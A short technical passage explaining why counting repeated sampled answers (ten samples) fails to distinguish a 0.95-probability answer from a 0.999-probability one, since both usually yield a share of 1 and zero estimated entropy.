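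If no probabilities are available, the operator can ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. With ten samples, the share of the most common answer can take at most ten values, so ties are frequent. An answer with a probability of 0.95 appears in all ten samples about 60% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.999 about 99% of the time. In most cases both answers get a share of 1 and an estimated entropy of 0, so neither measure distinguishes them.
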